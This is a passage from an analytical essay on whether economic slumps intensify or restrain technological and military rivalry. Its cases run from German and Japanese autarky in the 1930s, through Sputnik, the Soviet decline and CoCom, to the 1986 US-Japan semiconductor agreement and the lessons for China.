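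Hitler went much further in August 1936, in a secret memorandum that became the basis of the Four-Year Plan. He wanted the army and the economy ready for war within four years and the fuel problem solved within 18 months, and he dismissed the cost as irrelevant. Synthetic petrol cost an estimated four or five times as much as imports, and synthetic rubber cost several times as much as natural rubber. Germany missed the 18-month deadline, but by 1940 synthetic plants supplied nearly half of its oil and almost all of its aviation fuel. Synthetic rubber output rose from almost nothing in 1936 to about 22,000 tonnes in 1939 and more than 100,000 tonnes in 1943.

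Rearmament explains the timing better than mass unemployment or a sudden foreign threat. Arms factories used up imported materials, Germany had little foreign currency to buy more, and its planners remembered the British naval blockade of the First World War. Germany had fewer than 2 million unemployed in 1936, and although Hitler's memorandum invoked Soviet strength, no foreign army was about to invade. The slump did contribute by closing export markets, which made the currency shortage worse. But Hitler had called for conquest in the east in the 1920s, before the Depression began, and the slump probably contributed most through the votes that helped bring him to power.

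Britain made more limited use of the same technology during the slump. It gave home-produced petrol a tax advantage in 1934, partly to help unemployed coal miners, and Imperial Chemical Industries opened a plant at Billingham the next year. The plant produced at most about 150,000 tonnes a year. In 1938 an official committee advised against a large expansion because Britain could import oil more cheaply and expected its navy to protect the tankers. The Depression was enough to produce a subsidy for a mining region in Britain, but the German programme also needed a government preparing for war.

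### Japan's imported oil and machines

Japan's depression was severe but short. The price of raw silk, Japan's main export to the United States, fell by about half, and farming villages suffered badly. Nationalist officers and their supporters blamed the political parties, the big business groups and treaties with the West. In September 1931 army officers seized Manchuria without the cabinet's approval, and naval officers murdered the prime minister the following May. By then the government had let the yen fall and begun to spend more, so Japan's economy recovered well before the American economy did.

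The army's plans for Manchuria, and its belief that Japan needed more raw materials for a long war, predated the crash. Economic distress made the public more willing to accept what the officers had done. But it can't explain why Japan kept expanding after its economy recovered. The full-scale war with China began in 1937, when Japanese industry was booming.

That war increased Japan's dependence on the United States, the country most likely to object to it. Around 1940 the United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil and many of its best machine tools. Japan adopted a large synthetic fuel programme in 1937, but in 1943 the plants produced only about 8% of the target. Japanese firms also had to import the special steels and high-pressure equipment that the process required. An attempt to replace an imported product can therefore fail because the country still depends on foreign equipment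 to make it.

In December 1939 the State Department asked American companies not to give Japan plans, equipment or technical information for producing high-grade aviation fuel, an early attempt to withhold know-how as well as goods. In 1940 the United States began requiring export licences for machine tools. After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, it froze Japanese funds, and the freeze became an oil embargo. That December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The United States imposed these restrictions in response to Japan's conquests, and by 1941 its own economy was growing very fast.

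*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) explains why a weaker country might start such a war, using the Second World War as an illustration. In the model, a dominant state can limit a challenger's access to resources or take some of its output. The challenger then invests less because it expects to keep only a share of the return, which depends on its military strength.

Suppose an investment of *I* produces output worth 20√*I*. A challenger that kept everything would invest 100, the point at which one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. Output would be 200, leaving a surplus of 100 after subtracting the investment. If the challenger has only a 40% chance of winning a war, it keeps about 40% of any extra output and invests 16. Output is then 80 and the surplus is 64. Peace on these terms wastes 36, and war follows if fighting would cost the two countries less than that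 in total. With an 80% chance of winning, the challenger would invest 64 and the waste would be only 4. A weak challenger is less likely to win, but it gets so little from peace that it may fight anyway, even if its economy is growing.

In this theory, the danger is greater when no institutions restrain the dominant state and the challenger has only a small sphere of influence. The Depression could have contributed by destroying the trade arrangements that restrained strong countries. However, the challenger in the model can only accept the terms or fight. Germany and Japan also tried to make substitutes for imports, and the model doesn't explain when a government will choose that over invasion. Germany built the factories and still invaded its neighbours, which suggests that self-sufficiency in the 1930s was often more a preparation for war than an alternative to it.

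### Sputnik in a recession

The American economy went into recession in August 1957, and unemployment reached 7.5% the following summer. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The satellite was harmless, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. A second Soviet satellite followed in November with a dog on board. In December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the rocket exploded on the pad.

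Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, opened hearings on missiles and satellites in November. President Dwight Eisenhower knew from secret flights over Soviet territory that the United States was in less danger than the public feared, but he could not say so without revealing the flights. His approval rating fell below 50% in the spring of 1958.

Washington created three lasting programmes within a year of Sputnik's launch. The Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency in February 1958, which later paid for the computer network that grew into the internet. Congress established NASA, the civilian space agency, in July. The National Defense Education Act followed in September and provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters of federal aid to schools had failed for years because of quarrels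 over segregation, church schools and local control. After Sputnik, they could present some of the same spending as defence.

The recession produced a different set of laws. In the spring of 1958 Congress extended unemployment benefits and put more money into housing and highways, which could create jobs quickly. A research agency or science scholarships would do little for a laid-off car worker that year. Eisenhower also resisted a large tax cut and worried about the deficit, so the recession gave him a reason to limit new missile spending. His administration had slowed military orders in 1957 to save money, which probably made the recession worse.

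A similar scare had occurred two years earlier, during an economic boom. At an air show in Moscow in July 1955, Soviet bombers apparently circled and flew past the crowd again, and American observers overestimated their number. Senators warned of a "bomber gap". In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested, although the economy was growing. This suggests that a security scare could increase military funding without a recession. It is weaker evidence about the education act, since no similar law followed the bomber scare.

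The recession may have mattered more in the politics that followed. It was a major reason Republicans lost 48 seats in the House of Representatives in November 1958, and the larger Democratic majority included many critics of Eisenhower's defence policy, who claimed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy used this "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for such missiles, and the true number was probably four. The United States was well ahead, but Kennedy's administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

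The recession helped the politicians who made the claim, but the claim came from Soviet rocket launches, Soviet boasts and poor intelligence. The new agencies and the education act were also already in place before the election. The recession therefore probably added little to the first response and somewhat more to the political influence of an exaggerated threat.

### The Soviet slump

Soviet growth began to fall around 1960 and halved between 1975 and 1980. The slowdown became an outright economic crisis only at the end of the 1980s. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, the political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that the slowdown was the main reason Moscow withdrew from its contest with the United States. By their account, defence took 15–20% of Soviet output in the early 1980s. The Soviet economy had never exceeded 57% of the size of the American one,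 even by a CIA estimate that many economists consider too generous.

The technological gap was much wider. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers and American ones made almost 8.7 million. Soviet generals worried less about their existing weapons than about coming American ones with better microelectronics. By the early 1980s senior officers wanted a crash programme for electronics, modelled on the effort that had produced Soviet hydrogen bombs and missiles in the 1950s. The economy had grown quickly in the 1950s, but now it was growing slowly, and the country already spent so much on arms that little was left for another programme of that size.

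Brooks and Wohlforth add that companies in the United States, Western Europe and Japan had begun to share the growing cost of research. One study they cite found that new alliances between firms in information technology and biotechnology rose from an average of 6.5 a year in 1970–75 to 271 a year in 1984–87. Soviet enterprises were shut out of these alliances, so even a well-funded national crash programme would have had to compete with the combined work of many countries' firms.

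A few months before he became Soviet leader in 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev told his party that only faster growth would allow the country to enter the new millennium as a great power. He could later put this appeal to national standing to an unusual use, arguing that a great power had to open its economy and spend less on the army. In the 1930s, German and Japanese leaders had used similar ambitions to justify closing their economies and spending more on their armies.

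At first, however, Gorbachev planned higher military spending for 1986–90, escalated the war in Afghanistan and agreed to send more arms to Soviet allies. He expected faster growth to pay for this, but the budget deficit rose from 2.4% of output in 1986 to 8.8% in 1988. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet army by half a million troops. Moscow also legalised foreign investment in 1987, for the first time since the 1920s, and in December 1988 it let foreigners hold majority stakes in joint ventures. Soviet officials hoped that Western partners would bring technology that their own industry could not develop.

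The Soviet slowdown can support opposite theories, depending on which years one examines. Beckley counts the Soviet Union among the slowing powers that turned to force, and it did invade Afghanistan in 1979. Brooks and Wohlforth emphasise the withdrawal that followed less than ten years later. A state may expand while it still has the means and retrench once they run out. If so, predicting how a government will respond to slower growth requires knowing what resources it has left.

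### Whether ideas mattered more

Robert English, a historian of Soviet thought, rejects this emphasis on economics. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), he faults Brooks and Wohlforth for neglecting the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev, who had come to believe that the conflict with the West was wrong as well as expensive. He accepts that economic decline was necessary for the reforms but denies that it was sufficient, because the leadership could have continued for years without reform.

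Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, reply that they never called retrenchment inevitable, only the most likely response. They complain that Robert English doesn't say how probable the alternatives were, but they say only that the odds were "heavily stacked" against continuing the old policy, which isn't much more precise.

Their best argument concerns people who disliked Gorbachev's ideas. If those ideas made economic decline seem to require retrenchment, Soviet hardliners should have reached a different conclusion from the same figures, but many did not. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, later joined the attempted coup against him, yet he agreed that isolation had left Soviet electronics behind. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the conservative prime minister, wanted closer economic ties with the West before Gorbachev pushed for them. Some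 of this testimony comes from interviews in 1998 and 1999, years after the Soviet collapse, so hindsight may have shaped it. Records of Politburo meetings in the early 1980s, where the party's top leaders discussed declining Soviet power, are more reliable evidence that the worry predated Gorbachev's leadership.

The agreement among hardliners had limits. Evangelista, in *Explaining the Cold War's end*, notes that Gorbachev's troop cuts met little open resistance when he announced them but a good deal when officials had to carry them out. Opponents eventually helped drive out his foreign minister and tried to overthrow Gorbachev himself. Evangelista also compares Gorbachev with Nikita Khrushchev, who made large cuts to Soviet ground forces in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet economy was growing at its fastest. A slump was therefore not necessary for military cuts, though Khrushchev kept control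 of Eastern Europe.

The argument is hardest to settle over the use of force. Evangelista reports that Gorbachev told the Politburo in July 1986 that the methods used to crush reform in Hungary and Czechoslovakia would no longer work. The budget deficit was still modest then, which favours an explanation based on Gorbachev's beliefs. But Soviet leaders had already ruled out invading Poland in 1980–81 because they thought they could not afford it. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* also draws on this evidence that retrenchment began before Gorbachev. Wohlforth argues that realist theories of power politics would predict that Moscow would appease the stronger superpower as its best response to decline.

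Economics probably explains the change in technology policy better than it explains the peaceful loss of Eastern Europe. Hardliners and reformers both wanted Western machines and partners, so Moscow might well have sought them under another leader. But another leader with the same deficit could have sent tanks into East Berlin in 1989, at least for a time, so Gorbachev's convictions seem to have mattered a great deal in the peaceful outcome.

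### The embargo and the allies' trade

Moscow sought Western technology, but CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, restricted its export. The United States and its allies founded CoCom in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty, whose members met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods. The lists eventually included computers, telecommunications and advanced machine tools. CoCom lasted until 1994.

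CoCom worked best in the 1960s, when the lists were fairly short. In the 1970s, during the easing of tension known as détente, members could ask for an exception if they thought a sale posed little military risk, and they obtained thousands each year. Washington also asked for exceptions for American firms, which made it harder to refuse other members' requests. One American company sold the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably helped make Soviet missiles more accurate.

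The United States tried to tighten the rules after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which split the alliance during a recession. Western European firms had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline carrying Siberian gas. When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Washington placed sanctions on the project, and in 1982 it extended them to foreign companies using American technology. In Britain, where more than 3 million people were unemployed, Margaret Thatcher complained about the layoffs. Though usually a firm supporter of President Ronald Reagan, she said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the ban, and Reagan lifted it that November.

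Hard times therefore weakened the embargo where workers and firms had the most to lose. The United States was also in recession, but Reagan imposed the sanctions even though the American manufacturer Caterpillar lost orders for pipe-laying machines to a Japanese competitor. He was more careful with farmers, who had many votes, and had ended an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981. Europeans asked why they should not sell turbines to the Soviets when Americans could sell them wheat.

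Commercial interests could also strengthen the controls. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had refused such requests before but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. American officials exposed the sale in 1987, when Congress was already angry about Japanese trade. Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports. The threat of losing the American market was persuasive because Japanese companies sold far more there than they could hope to sell in the Soviet Union.

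Nobody knows how much CoCom slowed Soviet technology. A US defence official estimated in 1978 that export controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10–12 years in the mid-1970s and that Soviet spying and purchases had cut it to 4–6 years by the mid-1980s. The figures for the 1970s are hard to reconcile, and the Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so it had an interest in showing large losses. The slump had not yet reduced Soviet spying, which was a cheap way to compete, and by the early 1980s the KGB had about 1,000 officers around the world working to obtain foreign technology.

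Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet system did more damage than the embargo. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing a new machine could make them miss one. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, the West had moved on to newer technology. One group of managers asked British suppliers to rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say that the valve should be turned three times anticlockwise with both hands.

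This conclusion need not contradict Brooks and Wohlforth's claim that Western restrictions gave Moscow a reason to moderate its foreign policy. Smuggling could supply a machine far more easily than it could replace the years of cooperation through which firms learn to improve one. Soviet law also kept foreign investors out until 1987, so Moscow itself caused much of the country's isolation. The embargo probably added to the pressure for change, but it did not cause the slowdown, which began in the Soviet economy itself.

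The episodes support the three views to different degrees:

| Episode | Crisis and nationalism intensify rivalry | Hard times restrain rivalry | Power and technology drive rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930s | Some support: the slump helped Hitler to power | Little: he ignored the cost | Some: Germany feared another blockade |
| Japan, 1930s | Some: distress helped the army | Little: expansion continued | Strong: it needed American oil and machines |
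| United States, 1957–58 | Little: a boom had seen a similar scare | Little: Eisenhower's caution only limited spending | Strong: Soviet rockets could reach American cities |
| Soviet Union, 1980s | Little after 1985 | Strong, but only after years of delay | Some: the electronics gap alarmed the generals |
| Western embargo, 1981–82 | Little: Afghanistan and Poland prompted it | Strong in Europe, weak in Washington | Some: the allies faced the same threat but disagreed |

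## The United States and Japan in the 1980s

In 1987, during a dispute over chips, President Reagan put 100% tariffs on some Japanese electronics, even though Japan relied on the United States for defence. It was the first penalty of its kind against Japan since the Second World War. This suggests that serious technological rivalry doesn't require a military threat, but the case isn't a perfect test, because American weapons used chips and some officials worried about depending on any foreign supplier.

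### The chip slump

American and Japanese companies competed hardest over DRAMs, the memory chips that hold a computer's working data. One maker's DRAM can replace another's, so buyers choose largely on price. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30% to 75%. Japanese chip makers belonged to large electronics groups with close ties to banks, so they could keep building factories during downturns, when smaller American firms stopped.

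American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell 8% in 1985, when American and Japanese chip makers had just added a lot of capacity. The price of one common DRAM chip fell from $31 to $3 in little more than a year. The five largest American chip makers lost $343 million in 1985 after making $1.3 billion the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987).

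Estimates of the job losses differ. The newspaper gives more than 40,000 for 1985. Irwin gives about 55,000 for the first nine months of that year, or nearly a fifth of the workforce at firms that sold chips on the open market. Irwin's count probably includes foreign plants, because it implies a workforce of about 275,000, more than the whole industry employed in the United States. Census data show that American chip employment fell by 19,400, or 10%, between 1984 and 1986.

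Weak demand contributed more to the slump than Japanese competition did. A US government working group attributed three-quarters of the American firms' lost revenue to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share. According to Tech Monitor, Japanese memory makers lost $4 billion in 1985–86, twice as much as their American competitors.

Irwin's history of the industry's complaints makes it possible to compare periods with and without a slump:

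| Period | US chip industry | Japanese competition | US economy | Response in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Slump | Slight | Recession | Industry did not press for trade measures |
| 1977–79 | Boom | Growing | Growth | Trade representative answered warnings with "so?" |
| 1981–82 | Slump | Strong in memory chips | Recession | Talks with Japan, few results |
| 1983–84 | Boom | Strong in memory chips | Growth | Executives eased the pressure |
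| 1985–86 | Slump | Dominant in memory chips | Growth | Trade agreement |

Neither an industry slump nor Japanese competition was enough by itself to win chip makers government help. A national recession did not strengthen their case either. In 1982 so many industries wanted help that chip makers struggled to get attention, but by 1985 the economy was in its third year of growth and few other industries were doing as badly. Five periods are too few to establish which conditions mattered, and others had also changed by 1985. A strong dollar had hurt American exporters, and Congress was angry about the trade deficit.

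### The agreement of 1986

In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the U.S. government to act against Japan, which it accused of keeping foreign chips out. American firms had 83% of their home market and 55% of Europe's, but only 11% of Japan's. Government economists were not convinced, because Japan had removed its formal quotas in 1975 and the figures might only mean that each country's firms sold best at home.

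The association's members disagreed about what to ask for. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) sold chips to other companies and supported import restrictions if talks failed. IBM made chips for its own computers but also bought many, so it wanted low prices. Its opposition helped remove the demand for restrictions from the petition. Micron, a small Idaho company that made only DRAMs, did not belong to the association. Ten days after the petition, Micron accused Japanese firms of dumping, which means selling abroad at less than a fair price. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor brought a similar case in September, and in December the Commerce Department took the unusual step of starting one itself.

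These cases pressed Japan to settle, because it would face heavy duties if it did not. In Congress, the industry relied on California's two senators, the Democrat Alan Cranston and the Republican Pete Wilson, whose state had about a third of American chip jobs. The House of Representatives voted 408–5 in May 1986 to recommend action if the talks failed. But the National Security Council opposed trade measures against an ally, and the Defense Department stayed neutral because some of its staff wanted cheap Japanese components.

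The governments reached an agreement in July and signed it in September. Japanese exporters had to report their costs to the Commerce Department, which used them to set a minimum American price for each company every quarter. A secret letter dealt with sales in Japan. *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), available in The World and Japan Database, records the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. The Japanese government wrote that it "considers that this can be realized". American officials treated this as a promise, but Japanese officials denied making one.

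The price floors were based on current production costs, but chips get cheaper to make as a factory gains experience. Suppose a chip costs $6 to make at first and $2 a year later. A company may sensibly charge $4 from the start, losing money early and earning it back later, but the floors prohibited this. Baldwin (1994) argues in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the floors harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. They guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, and Japanese firms accounted for about 90% of that business. The floors also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for chips than their foreign competitors did.

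Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) tried to raise export prices by getting companies to produce less. When computer sales recovered, DRAMs became scarce, and Japanese firms made about $1.2 billion on one type of DRAM alone in 1988. Irwin cites a rough estimate that the U.S.-Japan chip agreement added 2,300 American chip jobs and cost chip buyers $1.2 billion, or about $520,000 per job. He worked for the White House's economic advisers during the dispute and dislikes the agreement, but Baldwin's analysis also suggests it was a poor way to help American industry.

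### Tariffs and Sematech

Within months, American firms complained that Japanese companies were still selling chips too cheaply in other countries, and foreign companies' share of the Japanese market had barely moved from 8.6%. In March 1987 the Senate voted 93–0 to urge enforcement, and in April Reagan imposed the tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Because the government had signed the agreement, the industry's complaint now put the government's own credibility at stake. Even agencies that had opposed the agreement supported the tariffs, because they feared that Congress would react badly to another failed deal.

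Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, since the tariffs gave Japanese companies a reason to obey the ministry. Washington lifted the tariffs related to dumping by November, but kept tariffs on $165 million of goods until 1991 because foreign companies' sales in Japan were still too low.

American chip makers also wanted public money. In August 1987 several of them formed Sematech, a research consortium whose spending the Pentagon matched. Its original goal was to regain world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the consortium would match Japan in equipment by then but not surpass it, and that Japanese factories would still produce chips more cheaply.

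Sematech first planned to spend more than 80% of its money internally, mainly on a factory of its own. It changed course in 1989 after learning that its members intended to buy less than 40% of their advanced equipment from American suppliers. By 1991, about half of its budget went to outside research, mostly to help those suppliers. GAO warned that better technology would not necessarily bring more American jobs, since several members were building factories abroad and partnering with Japanese competitors.

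### The sale of Fairchild

Security and commercial interests are especially hard to separate in the case of Fairchild Semiconductor, whose former employees had founded Intel and many other Silicon Valley companies. By 1986 it was losing money, and its chief executive, Donald Brooks, invited the Japanese company Fujitsu to buy it. Fujitsu offered about $200 million for 80% of the company.

Senior Pentagon officials disagreed about selling Fairchild to Fujitsu, according to the Los Angeles Times. Stephen Bryen pointed out that Cray supercomputers, which American intelligence used, needed fast chips from both companies. A merger would leave Cray with one fewer supplier, and Fujitsu also made competing supercomputers. Richard Armitage thought Fujitsu would bring useful technology to Fairchild. Some of the alarm was also selective, since Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled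 company, and Washington had not tried to stop that purchase in 1979.

The government had no legal power to block Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild on security grounds. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige instead attacked it in public, while the Justice Department prolonged its competition review, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. National Semiconductor, whose chief executive had criticised the sale, later bought Fairchild for $122 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *National Gets OK to Buy Fairchild* reported. Brooks blamed his competitors for stirring up the security fears. Bitterness may have shaped his view, but National did gain from the failed sale, paying about half of what Fujitsu's offer implied Fairchild was worth.

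In 1988 Congress gave the president the power that Baldrige had lacked. Under the Exon–Florio provision, the president can block a foreign takeover if there is credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security. The provision grew partly out of a dispute with Japan, an ally, but President George H. W. Bush first used it against a Chinese state company, which he ordered in February 1990 to sell an aircraft-parts maker in Seattle.

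### Toshiba and the fighter plane

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's sale of propeller equipment to the Soviet Union involved a real military threat, though the threat came from the Soviets rather than Japan. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92–5 to ban imports from Toshiba, the electronics company whose subsidiary had made the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987). Republican members of the House smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate bill also covered Kongsberg, but public anger fell mostly on Toshiba. Clyde Prestowitz, a former US trade negotiator, told The Christian Science Monitor that the case had become a focus for "a lot of scattered feelings" against Japan.

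Congress had calmed down by the time it passed the law in 1988. Toshiba employed 6,000 Americans and spent $3 million on lobbying, and American companies that used its parts lobbied too. Senator Jake Garn of Utah, who wrote the ban, called the lobbying campaign the most intense in his 14 years in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba*. The Reagan administration also threatened a veto to protect relations with Tokyo. The final import ban spared the parent company, which lost only its sales to the US government for three years.

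The next quarrel concerned a fighter plane called the FSX. Japan wanted to design it alone, but Pentagon officials persuaded Japan to base it on the F-16 and develop it with the American company General Dynamics. The governments signed an agreement in November 1988. Critics in Congress, led by Senator Alan Dixon of Illinois, said Japan should simply buy F-16s, which would be cheaper and would reduce the American trade deficit with Japan of about $50 billion. They also feared that the project would help Japanese companies build airliners to compete with Boeing's.

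The Bush administration renegotiated the terms in 1989, securing about 40% of the production work for American firms and restricting access to the software that controls the plane in flight. The Senate then voted 52 to 47 against Dixon's attempt to block the deal. Congress passed further restrictions, but Bush vetoed them, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. Japanese engineers wrote their own flight-control software, and the plane entered service in 2000 at a much higher price than an F-16.

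American unemployment was only about 5% in 1989, and the chip industry had recovered. The FSX dispute therefore shows that fear of losing an industry and resentment over trade could together lead the United States to withhold technology from an ally, even without a recession.

### Anger on both sides

American executives described competition with Japan as a war. Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor said that the United States was "at war with Japan", though an economic one, and Intel's Robert Noyce said that Japanese firms were "out to slit our throats". Both men ran companies that wanted government help. In a 1989 Harris poll for *Business Week*, 68% of Americans said Japan's economy was a greater threat to their country's future than Soviet military power, and 22% said the opposite.

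Also in 1989, the politician Shintaro Ishihara and Sony's chairman, Akio Morita, published *The Japan That Can Say No*. Ishihara claimed that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. The book was a bestseller, but most Japanese continued to tell government pollsters that they felt friendly towards the United States. The Japanese chip industry has resented the market-share target for longer, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan titled its account of the target *The Absurd “20% Share Problem”*.

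The 1989 poll came three years after the chip agreement and two years after the tariffs, so it can't show that the public demanded either. The companies and the two Californian senators had pressed for both long before the poll. Public anger probably mattered more in the FSX dispute, in which no large American industry was in immediate trouble.

### Why the dispute faded

The dispute over chips began to ease before Japan's economy crashed. Computer sales recovered in 1987–88, and most American chip makers had left DRAMs for more profitable products. From 1988 to 1992, sales of microprocessors and similar chips, in which Intel was especially strong, grew by more than 20% a year, compared with about 7% for memory chips. The Sematech consortium probably helped less than these market changes. The General Accounting Office's *Federal Research* (July 1992) found it unclear how much Sematech had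 contributed to stopping the decline in American market share.

Three American chip buyers, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem, formed a lobby in 1989 to oppose the price floors, and the two governments dropped the floors when they renewed the agreement in 1991. They moved the 20% target into the main text but stated that it was not a guarantee. A US negotiator called the new agreement "much more businesslike" than the old one. Japan's economy was still growing by more than 3% that year, so its later slump can't explain the better atmosphere.

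Japan's crash helped the United States get the market share it wanted. Tokyo share prices fell by about 60% between the end of 1989 and August 1992, and the Japanese economy grew by only about 1% a year for the rest of the decade. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2% in late 1992, which Irwin attributes partly to Japan's weak economy and partly to MITI's pressure on buyers. When a market shrinks, foreign companies' share of it can rise even if their sales don't. For example, if they sell $18 million of chips a year and the market shrinks from $100 million to $90 million, their share rises from 18% to 20%.

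The crash also made Japan seem less threatening, since few people still expected its economy to overtake the American one. One of Japan's main advantages had been that its banks financed new chip factories during downturns, but bad loans probably made them less able to do so. South Korean firms took over much of the memory market, and Samsung had passed Toshiba as the largest DRAM maker by about 1993. The American price floors had helped the Korean firms by raising world prices, and their success gave American computer makers another supplier.

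Micron brought a dumping case against the Korean firms in 1992. The final duties ranged from 0.74% to 7.19%, and Americans did not panic about South Korea as they had about Japan. An industry's complaint seems to become a national dispute only when the rival country is large enough to frighten people outside the industry.

The American recession of 1990–91 did not revive the chip dispute, even though the share of Americans who viewed Japan favourably in Gallup polls fell from about two-thirds in 1989 to less than half in early 1992. Politicians were now more concerned about cars. Bush took the heads of the three big American car makers to Tokyo in January 1992. In 1995 the Clinton administration threatened 100% tariffs on $5.9 billion of Japanese luxury cars, although Japan was by then in a long slump.

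The recovery of American chip makers therefore best explains why the dispute cooled, and Japan's crash best explains why it did not return. In 1996 the two governments replaced the agreement with one that had no market-share target. Clary and others who think hard times restrain rivalry expect a government to make peace because its own economy is in trouble. Here, Japan's economic trouble made the United States less worried, which fits the view that states respond to each other's expected strength.

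### How far the case applies to China

The US-Japan alliance restrained both sides. Japan depended on American protection and the American market, so it accepted terms it disliked and did not answer the 1987 tariffs with tariffs of its own. In Washington, diplomats and some defence officials defended Japan against the chip industry and Congress. China has no such defenders in the Pentagon, and it has used rare earths to retaliate.

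American companies also wanted different things in the two disputes. In the 1980s chip makers asked Washington to raise Japanese prices and help them sell more in Japan, whereas Nvidia has lobbied against controls on its sales to China. Industry pressure can explain most of the 1986 agreement, but not why Washington later stopped its own firms from selling their best products to China. The FSX dispute is a closer comparison because it was about withholding technology, and Japan, like China, developed its own after being refused.

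How much Japan and China differ in economic size depends on the measure. Japan's economy reached just over 70% of the size of the American one in 1995, when a strong yen inflated the figure, and China's reached about 75% in 2021. But Japan had only half as many people as the United States, and its income per person had already caught up, so it had little room to grow faster. China has four times as many people as the United States and about a sixth of its income per person.

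Military use is probably the most important difference between the Japanese and Chinese cases. Once Japan's economy stalled and American chip makers recovered, Washington had little reason to fear Japanese chips, because Japan was not going to use them against American forces. A Chinese slump might end the fear that China will dominate the chip business, but American planners would still worry about what the Chinese army could do with advanced AI.

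## Do nationalist publics push leaders, or do leaders use nationalism?

American chip makers and their senators demanded action against Japan years before a Harris poll recorded public alarm about the Japanese economy. Voters may matter more in the contest with China, which has lasted longer and touched more people's jobs. Economic hardship can affect technology policy through the public only if it makes voters more nationalistic and their nationalism then changes how the government treats a rival. Researchers know much more about how hardship affects votes than about how votes affect policy.

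### Elections after a crash

In *Going to Extremes* (2015), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch collected the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. They tracked parties' vote shares after systemic banking crises, in which many banks fail or need rescue. Their figures for extremist parties start in 1919, because earlier parties are too hard to classify.

Far-right parties won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Far-left parties made no comparable gain. Funke and colleagues also compared financial crises with other recessions, allowing for growth and inflation. The table gives the estimated rise in the far-right vote after five years, relative to its starting level:

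| Type of downturn | 1919–2014 | 1919–38 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession with a financial crisis | 39% | 46% | 43% |
| Ordinary recession | 8% | 25% | 9% |
| Very deep recession without a financial crisis | 12% (uncertain) | 29% | 34% (very uncertain) |

These percentages are converted from logarithms, so they are somewhat higher than Funke and colleagues' headline figure of 30%. A 39% rise would take a party from 10% of the vote to about 14%.

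Since 1950, ordinary recessions have done little to help the far right. Funke and colleagues also say that deep recessions without a crash have no similar effect, but this is less certain because such recessions are so rare that the true effect could easily be zero or twice the post-war estimate of 34%. Between the wars, every kind of downturn helped the far right, and the differences in how much they helped could be due to chance.

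Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may forgive a slump caused by an oil shock or a war but blame politicians for a banking crisis, especially if the government bails out the banks, though they did not test this explanation. The rise in the far-right vote is no longer statistically clear after about eight years, so by this estimate the crash of 2008 had lost much of its effect on voting when the United States imposed its first tariffs on China in 2018.

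A financial crisis also weakens governments. Since 1950, governing parties have lost about 4 percentage points of the vote after a crisis, and parliaments have gained roughly one party. If Clary is right that veto players keep existing policies in place, a crisis could make it harder for a government to become either more hostile or more conciliatory toward a rival. This would matter less for American export controls, which a president can impose without assembling a majority.

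Another reason the study is a poor guide to the United States is that it measures nationalism by votes for far-right parties and leaves out presidential elections. It therefore misses nationalists who take over a major party, as Donald Trump did. European far-right parties have campaigned mainly against immigrants and the European Union, so a vote for one of them is weak evidence of whether the voter wants to keep advanced chips from China.

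### Chinese imports and European votes

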